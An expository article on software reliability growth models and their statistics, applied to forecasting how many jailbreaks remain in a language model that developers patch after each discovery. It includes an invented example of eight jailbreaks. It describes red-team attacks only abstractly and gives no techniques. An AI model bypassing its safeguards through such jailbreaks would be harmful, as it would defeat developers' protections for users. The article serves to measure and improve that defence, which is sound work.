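# Software reliability growth models and the patching of AI failures

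## Inferring remaining faults from past failures

A software reliability growth model is a probability model that forecasts a program's failures from the times of its earlier failures, each followed by a repair. Engineers have used such models since the early 1970s, mostly to decide when a program has had enough testing. Testers run the program until it fails, programmers find and correct the cause, and testing resumes. If the corrections work, the program tends to run longer before each new failure, and the lengthening gaps provide information about the undiscovered defects. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, follow a routine that looks similar. Users find a way round a model's refusals, the developers close it off, and users look for another. Whether the same inference works for language models depends on whether its assumptions about the program, the testers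 and the repairs still hold.

### Failures, faults and exposure

A courier's pricing program might work correctly except that it charges nothing for any parcel over 30 kilograms bound for an island. Each time a clerk enters such a parcel and gets a price of zero, that is a failure. The mistake in the code is the fault, a persistent defect that produces failures on certain inputs. One fault can cause thousands of failures, or none for years if nobody sends heavy parcels to islands. *Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002) defines a failure as the point at which the user perceives that the program no longer delivers the expected service, so someone has to decide what the expected service is before anyone can count failures.

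The fault rate is how often one fault would cause a failure, per unit of exposure, if it were left unfixed. Exposure is the amount of use, measured in running time, miles for a car or, here, parcels priced. If one parcel in 2,000 is both heavy and island-bound, and the office prices 500 parcels a day, the fault causes a failure every four days on average. The rate depends on the courier as much as on the code. A system's operational profile is the mix of inputs it receives in use, with their frequencies. A second courier who serves an archipelago might see one such parcel in 50, which would give the same fault forty times the rate per parcel. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that two people can likewise use an identical language model service and meet failures at different rates.

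Adding up the rates of all the faults still present after the repairs made so far gives the residual failure rate. With k faults left, it is

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₖ

and each successful repair strikes one term from the sum. The addition presupposes that faults cause failures independently of one another. Lyu defends this with a 1979 check by the engineer John Musa, who looked for correlations in failure data from 15 projects and found none of significance.

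### Reading the gaps

Software failures can be described with probabilities even though an ordinary program that fails once on a given input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault. As Littlewood and Strigini (2000) point out in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, nobody knows which inputs will come next or which of the untried ones would produce a failure.

In the simplest model, each fault has a small, constant chance of causing a failure at every moment of use, however long it has gone without causing one. The waiting time until its first failure then follows an exponential distribution. The probability of no failure during an exposure t is e^(−λt), where λ is the fault's failure rate, and the average wait is 1/λ. A fault with a rate of one failure per 100 hours has a 37 percent chance of causing no failures in 100 hours of testing, and a 5 percent chance of causing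 none in 300. Failures that occur independently at some average rate form a Poisson process, which *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) compares to phone calls reaching a switchboard. The process is called "nonhomogeneous" if the average rate changes as testing goes on.

Lyu prints a typical failure record, with 24 failures in 70.7 hours. The gaps between failures lengthen from 0.5, 1.2 and 2.8 hours at the start to 5.2, 7.2 and 10.7 at the end, but unevenly (the eighth and thirteenth are both 0.9 hours), so judging the trend by eye is risky. Modellers usually rely on maximum likelihood instead, which means choosing the parameter values that would have made the observed record most probable. For a constant rate λ and n failures in T hours, the likelihood is λⁿe^(−λT), which peaks at λ = n/T. This gives 0.48 failures per hour for the first twelve failures, which took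 25.2 hours, and 0.26 for the next twelve, which took 45.5. Fitting a growth model applies the same principle to a falling rate, by finding the starting rate and pattern of decline that best fit all 24 gaps together.

Two dozen failures are weak evidence that the program improved, though. If it had never improved, its first dozen failures would still come this quickly, relative to the second dozen, about once in thirteen runs.

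Improvement is also likely to slow down, because faults that cause failures often tend to show up first, and programmers repair them first. The National Academies, in a report on the testing of US defence systems, give this as the reason for larger gains in earlier tests. Late in testing, the time between failures may be long, and each further repair increases it only slightly.

### Three different questions

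Testers want to know how often the system fails now, how many faults remain, and how much more testing they need to reach a target. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) lists estimates closely related to all three among the uses of a fitted model. One calculation can answer all three questions, so it is easy to treat them as one.

Musa and Ackerman work through an example with 98 failures in 11.03 hours of processor time. Their fitted model estimates that the current rate is about 0.85 failures per hour, down from about 13 at the start. It also estimates that endless testing would produce 105 failures in total, about seven more than have already occurred, and that reaching the testers' target would take about 4.9 more hours of processor time. The 95 percent limits are wide: 0.47 to 1.47 failures per hour for the current rate, 3 to 17 for the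 remaining failures, and roughly 2 to 10 hours for the extra testing.

People most often ask how many faults remain, but that number alone is little help in judging a program's reliability. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software faults vary enormously in size, so an assessor also needs to know how much each remaining fault contributes to the failure rate. The classic evidence is Adams's study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that a hundred such faults together produce 100/5,000 = 0.02 failures a year, while a single fault that causes a failure every five years produces 0.2. The program with a hundred faults is therefore ten times as reliable as the program with one and, if their failures do equal harm, ten times as safe.

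Two programs with the same current failure rate can also differ in how much further testing would improve them. Suppose both fail 0.02 times a year, one because of a single fault with a 50-year interval and the other because of those hundred 5,000-year faults. Successfully repairing the fault behind the next failure would make the first program perfect but reduce the second's failure rate by only one percent.

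None of these figures reflects how much harm a failure does. A misprinted label and a lost shipment each count as one failure unless testers sort failures by severity, as Musa and Ackerman recommend.

### Where the models came from

Hardware engineers studied reliability growth before software engineers did. In 1964 J. T. Duane noticed that the cumulative failures of aircraft accessories under development rose along a straight line when plotted against test time on logarithmic scales. In 1972 Jelinski and Moranda published one of the first software models, in which every repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount. *A Bayesian Reliability Growth Model for Computer Software* (Littlewood and Verrall, 1973) treated the effect of a repair as uncertain. *A theory of software reliability and its application* (Musa, 1975) measured exposure by the time a processor spends running the program,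 instead of the calendar time used in earlier models. *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures* (Goel and Okumoto, 1979) modeled failures as a nonhomogeneous Poisson process.

The early models do not use information about the program's internal structure. Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, describe the program as a black box whose only output of interest is the sequence of times between failures. This makes the models easy to apply to almost anything that fails and gets repaired, which is part of their appeal for language models too.

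More than ten years after the first software reliability growth models appeared, Littlewood and Sofer saw little acceptance of them among practitioners and suspected that poor predictions were the reason. By 2000, Littlewood and Strigini were calling growth modelling "probably one of the most successful techniques available", provided that suitable data exist. Such data were scarce for a long time. The retrospective *1970s the founding decade of software reliability research* (2024) notes that, regrettably, even the standard 1987 textbook by Musa and two colleagues, which drew on work from the 1970s, relied on small datasets.

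### Jailbreaks as bugs

A language model generates text in reply to requests written in ordinary language. Its developers train it to refuse some requests, such as those for help building weapons, and often add filters that check its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input, or a way of writing inputs, that makes the model give answers the training or filters should have stopped. Some jailbreaks work for only a single request, while those that work across a whole range of forbidden requests are called universal jailbreaks.

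A patch is any change that developers make to stop a known failure, such as updating a filter, training the model further or replacing the model. A release is a version of a model, with its safeguards, as users get it. Zhao writes that this configuration includes the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), the standing instructions that the developer places before the user's text, the filters and the routing of requests. Zhao warns that changing the configuration can invalidate earlier evidence.

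Patching jailbreaks resembles debugging. The harmful answer corresponds to the failure, the weakness in the release that lets the technique work to the fault, the attackers' queries or hours to the exposure, and the patch to the repair. If each new jailbreak took longer to find than the last, a developer could fit a growth model to the times between discoveries and estimate the current rate, the number of jailbreaks still to be found, and the hours of attack needed to reach some target.

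However, jailbreakers try to make the system fail, unlike the clerks at the courier's office. Zhao puts resistance to adversaries under security, and holds that claims about reliability in ordinary use cannot replace a separate security argument. This does not rule out using a growth model on attack data, but the operational profile would have to describe what attackers try, which is harder to specify than what customers send.

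### Four conditions

For any system, a forecast based on the times between past failures requires a stable population of faults, a meaningful measure of time, repairs that remove faults, and future inputs that resemble past ones.

The fault population matters because the models treat testing as gradually removing faults from it. In the Jelinski–Moranda model, a program starts with a fixed number of faults, and repairs can only lower that number. According to the National Academies, growth models generally assume that fixes are the only changes between one test and the next. Adding a feature to a courier program halfway through testing violates this assumption, since new code brings new faults. A new release of a language model might also violate it if the developer has changed much more than the patches required.

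Time in these models has to measure something that gives faults the opportunity to cause failures. If the testers take two weeks off, the calendar shows two weeks without failures, but the program is no better than before. Lyu reports that every model before 1975 used calendar time, and that predictions improved once Musa replaced it with processor time. For jailbreaks, the candidates are queries or hours of attack effort, though an hour of an expert's work may not be equivalent to an hour of a beginner's.

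Repairs fail more often than the simplest models allow. Sommerville (2008), in *Reliability growth models*, notes that programmers sometimes fail to fix the intended fault and sometimes add a new one, which may cause failures more often than the original did. Some later models account for this on average. Even so, Littlewood and Strigini regard growth models as sophisticated trend fitting and warn that they miss short-term reversals, such as those caused by a botched fix. The British nuclear industry goes further and treats any changed program as a new one whose reliability must be demonstrated from scratch.

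The remaining condition is that each fault is as likely to come up in real operation as in testing, which *Function Based Nonlinear Least Squares and Application to Jelinski–Moranda Software Reliability Model* (2011) lists among the Jelinski–Moranda assumptions. The National Academies give a hardware example in which test conditions change. Engineers test a system in the cold and fix some defects, then test it in the heat, where it fails more often even though it contains fewer defects. Those repairs don't affect the weather, but patching a language model may change the inputs that the next forecast has to cover, because attackers can see that a technique has stopped working and switch to another.

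## The Jelinski–Moranda model: faults of equal size

Jelinski and Moranda met all four conditions by assuming them. Their program starts with N faults, a fixed but unknown number, and every fault has the same rate φ per unit of exposure. Each failure reveals one fault. Programmers remove it at once and never add another, which is a lot to ask of a patch to a language model. The failure rate just before the i-th failure is then

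λᵢ = φ(N − i + 1)

A program with 20 faults, each with a rate of 0.01 per hour, starts at 0.20 failures per hour. The rate drops to 0.19 after one repair and to 0.01 when one fault is left, so the average time to the next failure grows from 5 hours to 100. Plotted against the number of repairs, the rate falls in equal steps and reaches zero after the 20th.

Hardly anyone defends the Jelinski–Moranda model as a description of real programs. Van Pul's *Asymptotic Properties of a Class of Statistical Models in Software Reliability* (1992) treats it as a natural starting point. Its flaws have wider importance because models by Musa and by Goel and Okumoto build on it, and Littlewood and Sofer believed that their criticisms of it also applied to those models.

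### Hidden discovery times

Joe and Reid (1985), in *On the Software Reliability Models of Jelinski-Moranda and Littlewood*, restated the model using the times at which failures occur instead of the gaps between them. In this version, each fault has a hidden discovery time, drawn independently from the same exponential distribution with rate φ. Statisticians call such times, sorted from earliest to latest, order statistics. The testers have seen the first n of them and want to know how many faults there are in total. Finkelstein, Tucker and Veeh, in *Confidence Intervals for N in the Exponential Order Statistics Problem*, compare this problem to that of a team that has cleared 112 landmines from a field and wants to know how many it missed.

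The staircase follows directly. If k faults are still hidden and each turns up at rate φ, the next discovery comes at rate kφ.

This version of the model also makes it easier to see why N is hard to estimate early on. A program with 100 faults, each with a rate of 0.01 per hour, and a program with 1,000 faults, each with a rate of 0.001, both start by producing one failure per hour on average. They differ only in how quickly that rate falls as faults are repaired. After eight repairs, it has fallen by 8 percent in the first program and 0.8 percent in the second. The times between failures are exponentially distributed, so they vary far too much for either decline to be noticeable.

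### The estimate of N

A gap of length t at rate λ has probability density λe^(−λt). Multiplying the densities of n gaps gives the likelihood:

L(N, φ) = φⁿ × N(N − 1)…(N − n + 1) × e^(−φT(N − w))

Here T is the total exposure, and w is an average of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, weighted by the gaps:

w = [0·t₁ + 1·t₂ + 2·t₃ + … + (n − 1)·tₙ] / T

During the i-th gap there are i − 1 repairs in place, so w is the number of repairs in place at a typical hour of testing. For any given N, the likelihood is highest when φ = n/[T(N − w)]. Substituting this value and setting the slope with respect to N to zero leaves an equation in N alone:

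1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − n + 1) = n/(N − w)

Spreij (1985) notes in *Parameter Estimation for a Specific Software Reliability Model* that the gaps between failures affect the estimate of N only through the single number w, even in a record of forty failures.

Littlewood and Verrall (1981), in *Likelihood Function of a Debugging Model for Computer Software Reliability*, found that the estimate is finite if and only if w exceeds (n − 1)/2. If the program never improved, w would average (n − 1)/2, since testers would spend about as much time with few repairs in place as with many. If w is at or below this threshold, the likelihood keeps increasing as N grows, so the best fit is an unlimited number of vanishingly small faults, which amounts to a constant failure rate of n/T.

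At the other extreme, w can be so high that the likelihood peaks at N = n, which gives an estimate of no remaining faults. Barendregt and van Pul (1995), in *On the estimation of the parameters for the Littlewood model*, prove a theorem that gives both cutoffs. For eight failures, they are 3.5 and about 5.06. Spreij's results imply that in a program that never improves, w has a standard deviation of about 0.76 around 3.5, so only about two standard deviations separate an estimate of infinitely many faults from an estimate of no remaining faults.

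### Eight invented jailbreaks

Suppose hired attackers find eight jailbreaks in a language model, after gaps of 2, 3, 5, 4, 9, 8, 14 and 20 hours of effort, and the developer patches each one before the attack resumes. The example is invented and takes all the assumptions of the Jelinski–Moranda model as true, including that every patch is perfect.

The gaps add up to 65 hours. The weighted sum is 3 + 10 + 12 + 36 + 40 + 84 + 140 = 325, so w = 325/65 = 5.0. This is above 3.5, so the estimate is finite. Solving the equation gives N ≈ 8.09. Among whole numbers, the likelihood is highest at N = 8, so the best estimate is that no jailbreaks remain.

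However, that estimate has only a slightly higher likelihood than very different ones. Each row of the table uses the best-fitting value of φ for its N.

| Faults at the start (N) | Still to be found | Log-likelihood | Average wait for the next jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | −22.94 | there is none |
| 9 | 1 | −23.05 | 32.5 hours |
| 10 | 2 | −23.22 | 20.3 hours |
| 12 | 4 | −23.52 | 14.2 hours |
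| 22 | 14 | −24.15 | 9.9 hours |
| unlimited | unlimited | −24.76 | 8.1 hours |

Increasing the number of faults in the model from eight to nine lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.10 but changes the forecast from "never" to "in 32.5 hours".

The usual 95 percent range includes every value of N whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the peak. The log-likelihood drops by 1.82 from N = 8 to an unlimited N, so the range has no upper limit. By this standard, the data are consistent with a failure rate that never fell, even though the last gap is ten times as long as the first.

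Simulations give some reason to trust the likelihood cutoff over simpler error bars. Van Pul simulated 10,000 tests of a program with 50 equal faults, stopping each test when any given fault had a 63 percent chance of having appeared. Ranges based on a normal approximation, which are symmetric around the estimate, contained the true N in only 77.6 percent of the tests, against a target of 95 percent. Ranges based on the likelihood contained it in 94.2 percent.

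The example is still borderline. Spreij worked out the exact distribution of w, and if the number of faults were unlimited, a value of 5.0 or more would occur with probability 121/5,040, or about 0.024. His one-sided 95 percent limit for these data would be N = 22. Two reasonable methods therefore give different answers about whether eight discoveries rule out an unlimited number of faults. Under both, anything from zero to 14 faults could remain, which would probably matter more to a developer deciding whether to stop paying the attackers.

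The estimate would also have misled the developer earlier. Repeating the calculation after the third jailbreak gives N = 3, and after the seventh it gives N = 7. In both cases the best estimate was that the attackers had already found every jailbreak, but they went on to find another.

The estimate changes again under Goel and Okumoto's model, a close relative in which the total number of faults is random and the failure rate declines smoothly with exposure without ever reaching zero. Van Pul (1993), in *Statistical Analysis of Software Reliability Models*, shows that no one can distinguish the two models using a single failure record, because for any fixed total number of faults they generate records with identical probabilities. Yet fitting Goel and Okumoto's model to the same eight gaps gives an expected total of about 10.1 faults, which leaves about two to find, at a current rate of roughly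 one jailbreak every 20 hours.

### Estimates from real records

The same problem occurs in real failure records with larger samples. Spreij re-estimated N as failures accumulated in a project at the Dutch Aerospace Laboratory. The estimate was 123 after 10 failures, 16 after 14, 111 after 20, and 39 after 30. The program eventually failed at least 40 times, so the estimate of 16 was far too low, as was its 70 percent upper limit of 18. Its 95 percent upper limit was 60. Spreij also showed that early in the testing of a program with many faults, about half of all estimates will be infinite even if every assumption of the model holds.

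Littlewood and Sofer found both extremes in Musa's published failure records. For a program labelled System 5, the estimate stayed infinite through the first 150 failures. For System 3, the estimate after each failure from the 25th to the 38th equalled the number of failures already seen, which implied that no faults remained, yet the program kept failing. System 40 had a similar stretch between its 76th and 99th failures.

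Forman and Singpurwalla showed that the estimate becomes reliable near the end of debugging, when almost all the faults are gone. Littlewood and Sofer answer that this is of little practical use, because testers never know that the end is near. An estimate of N close to n doesn't show that debugging is nearly finished, since such estimates occur at every stage.

Even a record with many failures can leave the number of faults very uncertain. Finkelstein and colleagues computed conservative 95 percent ranges for sixteen of Musa's records, and four of the ranges have no upper limit. One of those four records has 375 failures and a best estimate of 2,535 faults, with a range from 814 to infinity. Another, with 192 failures, has an infinite best estimate. The ranges are narrow when the gaps between failures lengthen strongly, such as 53 to 56 faults for a record with 53 failures, but those figures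 hold only if the faults really are equal in size.

### Why the errors lean towards optimism

The model's estimates are usually too optimistic as well as unstable. In almost every record that Littlewood and Sofer analysed, the model predicted higher reliability than the program turned out to have.

They attribute the error to the model's assumption that each fix lowers the failure rate by the same amount. Testers tend to find the largest faults first, so the true rate falls steeply and then levels off, but the model can fit only a straight line. The early drop makes the fitted line too steep, and by the end of the record it lies below the true rate.

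Suppose a program has four faults that each cause 0.1 failures per hour and forty that each cause 0.001. Its total failure rate starts at 0.44 per hour. If testers find the four large faults first, the rate falls by 0.1 at each repair, to 0.04. A line through those points reaches zero before the fifth repair, which wrongly suggests that testing is nearly done. Forty faults remain, the program still fails every 25 hours on average, and repairing the next fault will barely lower the rate.

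Littlewood and Sofer checked this explanation against the data. If the model is fitting a straight line to a flattening curve, adding later failures should make the line shallower and lower its starting point, so the estimate of the program's initial failure rate should fall as the record gets longer. The estimate fell in every one of Musa's records that they analysed, and they knew of no other explanation for such a consistent pattern.

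The assumption that all faults are the same size looks at least as doubtful for jailbreaks as for software faults. It implies that patching a universal jailbreak would lower the failure rate by the same amount as patching one that works only for a single, oddly phrased request.

### What Bayesian versions repair

Maximum likelihood uses only the best-fitting value of N, even when other values fit almost as well. A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution over the unknown quantities (the prior), updates it with the data, and averages the forecast over all the values that remain plausible.

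Littlewood and Sofer's version replaces N with the initial failure rate, Nφ. On a graph of failure rate against repairs, Nφ is the height at which the line starts. The data come from that end of the line, so they determine Nφ fairly well. N is the number of repairs at which the line reaches zero, and a small error in the slope greatly changes its estimate. Littlewood and Sofer gave both Nφ and φ flat priors, which favour no value in advance.

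For the eight invented jailbreaks, their formulas give a 35 percent probability that none remain, a 40 percent probability that two or more do, and a 4 percent probability that more than 14 do. This is a far more sensible summary of 65 hours of attack than an estimate of "none". With so few discoveries, though, the probabilities depend a good deal on the flat priors. A developer with experience of earlier releases might prefer priors that reflect it. *A sequential Bayesian generalization of the Jelinski–Moranda software reliability model* (2006) offers one way to do this, with adjustable priors for the number of faults remaining and for their rate.

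On Musa's records, the Bayesian version did better than maximum likelihood every time, most clearly where maximum likelihood had estimated that no faults remained. But it was still too optimistic in most cases, because it still assumed that each fix lowers the failure rate by the same amount.

Others reached similar conclusions. A memorandum titled *Estimating the number of faults in a software program using an exponential model* (1987) compares three estimators, one of them Bayesian, and suggests, without proof, that the problem lies in the exponential model rather than the estimation method. Shape of Code's *Estimating the number of distinct faults in a program* (2018) attributes the problem to the data, because the dates on which distinct faults first appeared do not contain enough information to choose between the candidate models.

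Failure records sometimes contain enough information to distinguish the equal-fault model from an alternative. Raftery (1986), in *Inference and prediction for a general order statistic model*, used Bayesian methods to compare it with a model in which faults become harder to find as debugging goes on. A record of 31 failures from a naval system did not clearly favour either model, but two longer records, with 136 and 107 failures, favoured the alternative. After 99 of the 107 failures, the equal-fault model gave a probability of less than 1 in 10,000 that eight or more were still to come, while the alternative gave 0.18. Eight more occurred. After all 107 failures, the equal-fault model gave a 95 percent probability that the system was free of faults, and the alternative gave 27 percent.

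## Littlewood's models: faults of unequal size

Raftery's longer records favoured a model in which faults become harder to find as debugging goes on. Bev Littlewood, of the City University in London, had already proposed two models in which later repairs tend to achieve less than earlier ones. Both drop the Jelinski–Moranda assumption that each repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount. As Littlewood and Sofer point out, even when a repair has certainly worked, nobody knows whether it removed a large fault (one with a high fault rate) or a small one.

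### A random rate after every repair

In the 1973 model of Littlewood and Verrall, each repair gives the program a new failure rate, picked at random from a distribution whose mean falls as repairs accumulate. The gap before the i-th failure is exponential with rate λᵢ, and λᵢ itself has a gamma distribution, which belongs to a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers. Tian (2023), in *SRE.3*, gives its density as

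f(λᵢ) = ψ(i)^α × λᵢ^(α−1) × e^(−ψ(i)λᵢ) / Γ(α)

where Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total probability one. The mean is α/ψ(i), so ψ(i) has to increase with i if repairs are to help on average. SMERFS, a program for fitting such models, offers β₀ + β₁i and β₀ + β₁i² as choices for ψ(i). The shape parameter α controls the scatter around the mean, with smaller values giving wider scatter.

Suppose α = 2 and ψ(i) = 10 + 5i hours. The mean rate before the second failure is 2/20 = 0.10 per hour, and after the repair it is 2/25 = 0.08. But the distributions of the two rates overlap so much that the new rate has a 42 percent chance of being higher than the old one. After ten repairs, there is still a 13 percent chance that the program fails more often than it did before them.

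The model therefore allows for repairs that make the program less reliable, which Jelinski and Moranda ruled out. If ψ(i) decreases, the model can also describe a program that is getting worse overall. Littlewood and Sofer suggest using it for records like that of Musa's System 5, where the estimate of N stayed infinite for so long.

But the 1973 model contains only a sequence of failure rates and no individual faults, so it cannot estimate how many faults remain. It also treats each rate as independent of the one before, whereas in a real program, removing an unusually large fault lengthens all the later gaps between failures. Miller (1985) notes in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth* that a program with three or more faults of unequal size cannot produce independent gaps, so the 1973 model does not describe a program with a fixed set of such faults.

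### Gamma-distributed faults

*Stochastic Reliability-Growth* (Littlewood, 1981) moved the randomness from the repairs to the faults. The program starts with N faults, and each causes failures at its own constant rate φ. The rates are independent draws from a gamma distribution with shape α and rate parameter β, so their density is proportional to φ^(α−1)e^(−βφ) and their mean is α/β. Despite its name, the rate parameter β is an amount of exposure, such as 100 hours. Repairs are immediate and perfect, as in the Jelinski–Moranda model.

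Testing changes the mix of faults. A fault with rate φ stays hidden through an exposure t with probability e^(−φt), which is high for small faults and low for large ones. To get the distribution of φ among the faults still hidden, multiply the original density by this probability:

φ^(α−1)e^(−βφ) × e^(−φt) = φ^(α−1)e^(−(β+t)φ)

The result is another gamma distribution, with the same shape α but with β + t in place of β. A hidden fault now has an average rate of α/(β + t). If testers have removed i faults, N − i are left, and the program's failure rate is

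λ = (N − i)α/(β + t)

This rate falls in two ways. Each repair raises i by one and immediately lowers the rate by α/(β + t), a step that shrinks as testing goes on. Between repairs, the rate declines smoothly as t grows, even though the program has not changed, because a longer run without failure is stronger evidence that the remaining faults are small. In the Jelinski–Moranda model, with N and φ known, the rate stays constant between repairs.

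For example, take 50 faults with α = 1 and β = 100 hours. The program starts at 50/100 = 0.5 failures per hour, and a first repair made almost immediately lowers the rate by 0.01. After 100 hours, testers have on average found half the faults. The rate is then 25/200 = 0.125, so repairing half the faults has removed three-quarters of the failure rate, and the next repair will lower it by only 0.005. If another 100 hours pass without a failure, the rate falls by a third, to 25/300, or about 0.083, without any repair.

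Miller notes that β can be read as earlier testing time. An exposure t changes β to β + t, so a program with β = 100 hours behaves like one that has already had 100 hours of testing. The form of the model therefore does not depend on when the clock starts, which is often an arbitrary choice.

The gamma distribution is mainly a convenience, though. Van Pul calls Littlewood's way of assigning rates to faults rather ad hoc, and reports that for many datasets the resulting estimates are no better than those of the Jelinski–Moranda model. If α and β are both very large, all faults have nearly the same rate, α/β, and the failure rate falls in nearly equal steps, as in the Jelinski–Moranda model. Miller adds that when the true model is close to this limit, chance variation in the data will often make the Jelinski–Moranda model fit better.

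Littlewood's model also has three unknowns to estimate instead of two. Van Pul constructed a record with failures at 1, 399.9 and 400.1 hours in a test of 709.5 hours. Its likelihood has two peaks, and the higher one is at the edge of the permitted range, where all faults are equal in size and none remain. A fitting program that only moves uphill from its starting point might stop at either peak. The record is artificial and suits the model badly, but it shows that an answer from such a program needs checking from several starting points.

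### What later repairs achieve

Large faults appear early because the chance that a particular fault causes the next failure equals its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates. In a program with 10 large faults, each at 0.1 failures per hour, and 1,000 small ones, each at 0.0001, the large faults contribute 1.0 failures per hour to the starting rate and the small ones 0.1. A large fault therefore causes the first failure with probability 1.0/1.1, or about 91 percent, even though only about one fault in a hundred is large.

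Miller's general formula gives the expected failure rate after an exposure t by weighting each fault's rate by the chance that the fault is still hidden:

λ(t) = λ₁e^(−λ₁t) + λ₂e^(−λ₂t) + …

In this example it becomes 1.0 × e^(−0.1t) + 0.1 × e^(−0.0001t).

| Hours of testing | Expected repairs so far | Expected failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.100 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 0.468 |
| 20 | 10.6 | 0.235 |
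| 50 | 14.9 | 0.106 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 0.099 |
| 200 | 29.8 | 0.098 |
| 1,000 | 105.2 | 0.090 |

The first 100 hours and 20 repairs cut the failure rate by a factor of eleven. The next 100 hours and ten repairs cut it by one percent. Halving it from there would take about 6,900 more hours and 495 more repairs. If the faults were ten universal jailbreaks and a thousand narrow ones, the developer would see rapid progress in the first two days of continuous attack and almost none in the following month, even though the patches were equally good throughout.

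Real records show the same slowing, though less abruptly. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used a growth model to estimate the mean time to the next failure of a command and control system at successive points in its testing. They then divided the total test time by that estimate.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Ratio, as published |
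|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22.1 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | 37.0 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54.1 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 70.1 |

Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Total test time was about 22 times the mean time to failure at the 40th failure and about 70 times at the 130th.

Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that this evidence comes from one program analyzed with one model, but they report finding the same pattern consistently in their own work. *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability* (Miller, 1988) reports a similar observation by Littlewood about a different collection of records. In those records, the current time between failures was at best about a hundredth of the accumulated test time, and for more reliable programs it could be less than a thousandth.

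Littlewood and Strigini argue that better models will not remove this limit, because it comes from how little information a failure record contains. Showing that a system is highly reliable from its failures alone requires observing it for a very long time. At the ratio of 70, it would take 70,000 hours of attack, or about 35 years of full-time work by one person, to show that the next jailbreak would take an average of 1,000 hours to find. Nobody knows whether that ratio holds for language models, but unequal faults are not unique to conventional software.

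### The sizes of real faults

Littlewood and Strigini cite, as dramatic support for their explanation of diminishing returns, the faults in Adams's IBM data that each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A thousand machines running for a year would have only an 18 percent chance of triggering a given fault of this kind, so ordinary testing before release would almost never find it.

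Forecasting depends on the shape of the whole distribution of fault rates, which a typical rate for the smallest faults doesn't determine. R. W. Phillips of IBM noticed that the relative number of faults at each rate was proportional to an inverse power of the rate, so smaller faults were always more numerous. Adams reported this pattern, and Miller turned it into a model. In one version of this law, there are ten times as many faults with rates above 0.0001 as with rates above 0.01, and a hundred times as many with rates above 0.000001.

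Experiments by Nagel and colleagues for NASA suggested a different pattern. The researchers debugged the same program repeatedly, each time starting from the original version and feeding it new random inputs. Large faults turned up in most runs and small ones in only a few, so the researchers could estimate each fault's rate separately, which is impossible from a single failure record. Miller describes a pioneering experiment with two programs written to each specification and 50 debugging runs for each program. The fault rates formed a roughly geometric sequence, such as 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, in which each rate was about the same fraction of the one before it. This fraction differed markedly between programmers.

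According to van Pul, few people have copied the method of repeated debugging because it is so slow. Shape of Code's *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* calls Nagel and Skrivan's 1982 report the must-read paper on software faults, but says it unfortunately remained mostly unknown. The post describes a literature search that found no model good enough to estimate a system's reliability. The most promising lead was statistical work from outside software on populations made up of groups of unequal size, such as undiscovered oil fields.

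The IBM and NASA patterns are hard to reconcile with a single law of fault sizes. Miller doubts that one pattern would always arise. He also shows that when two programs that each follow a geometric pattern become modules of a larger program, the larger program does not generally follow one. A language model's safeguards combine training, filters and other components, so a pattern found in one component might not describe the whole release.

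### Three curves through the same past

Each assumption about fault sizes implies a different curve for M(t), the expected number of failures by exposure t. Three of these curves are in common use:

Goel–Okumoto: M(t) = N(1 − e^(−φt))

Musa–Okumoto: M(t) = (1/θ) × ln(1 + λ₀θt)

Duane: M(t) = kt^b, with b between 0 and 1

The Goel–Okumoto curve corresponds to faults of equal size. It rises steeply at first and then levels off at N, so only a finite number of failures will ever occur. Its slope, which is the failure rate, falls by the same amount with each expected failure.

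In Musa and Okumoto's model, the failure rate starts at λ₀ and falls by the same percentage with each expected failure, about 2 percent if θ = 0.02. The rate never reaches zero, and the expected total number of failures grows more and more slowly but without limit. Miller links this model to Nagel's geometric sequences because the rates of its small faults approximately form such a sequence.

The Duane curve, a straight line on logarithmic scales, follows from the inverse power law that Phillips found at IBM. It also has no ceiling and eventually climbs faster than the Musa–Okumoto curve. With b = ½, testers have to double the number of repairs to halve the failure rate. The curve implies an infinite failure rate at the start of testing, which is impossible for a real program.

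The curves also imply different returns on testing. Littlewood and Strigini tabulated a ratio equal to the test time multiplied by the current failure rate. Under the Musa–Okumoto model, this ratio levels off at 1/θ, while under Duane's it equals b times the number of failures so far and grows without limit. In the command and control record, the ratio stays between 0.52 and 0.55 times the number of failures from the 40th failure to the 130th, roughly as Duane's model predicts. The match may be partly due to whichever growth model produced the estimates.

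The eight invented jailbreaks, found over 65 hours of attack, show how much depends on the choice. Fitting each curve to them by maximum likelihood gives these forecasts:

| Curve | Log-likelihood | Average wait at the current rate | Expected in the next 65 hours | Expected in the next 1,000 hours | Expected ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel–Okumoto | −24.00 | 19.6 hours | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
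| Musa–Okumoto | −23.84 | 17.1 hours | 2.8 | 12 | no limit |
| Duane | −24.13 | 11.8 hours | 4.9 | 47 | no limit |

All three curves have two adjustable parameters and pass through eight failures at 65 hours. Their log-likelihoods differ by less than 0.3, which is too little to justify preferring any of them. The highest forecast is about three times the lowest for the next 65 hours, and 22 times the lowest for the next 1,000 hours. The estimated number of remaining jailbreaks could be about two or unlimited, depending on the curve.

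The reason is that a test record contains almost no information about faults that would cause far less than one failure, on average, during the test. A jailbreak that attackers would find once in 10,000 hours has less than a 1 percent chance of appearing in a 65-hour test. There could be no faults this rare or rarer, or a million, and the first eight discoveries would look much the same as long as the combined rate of those faults was low.

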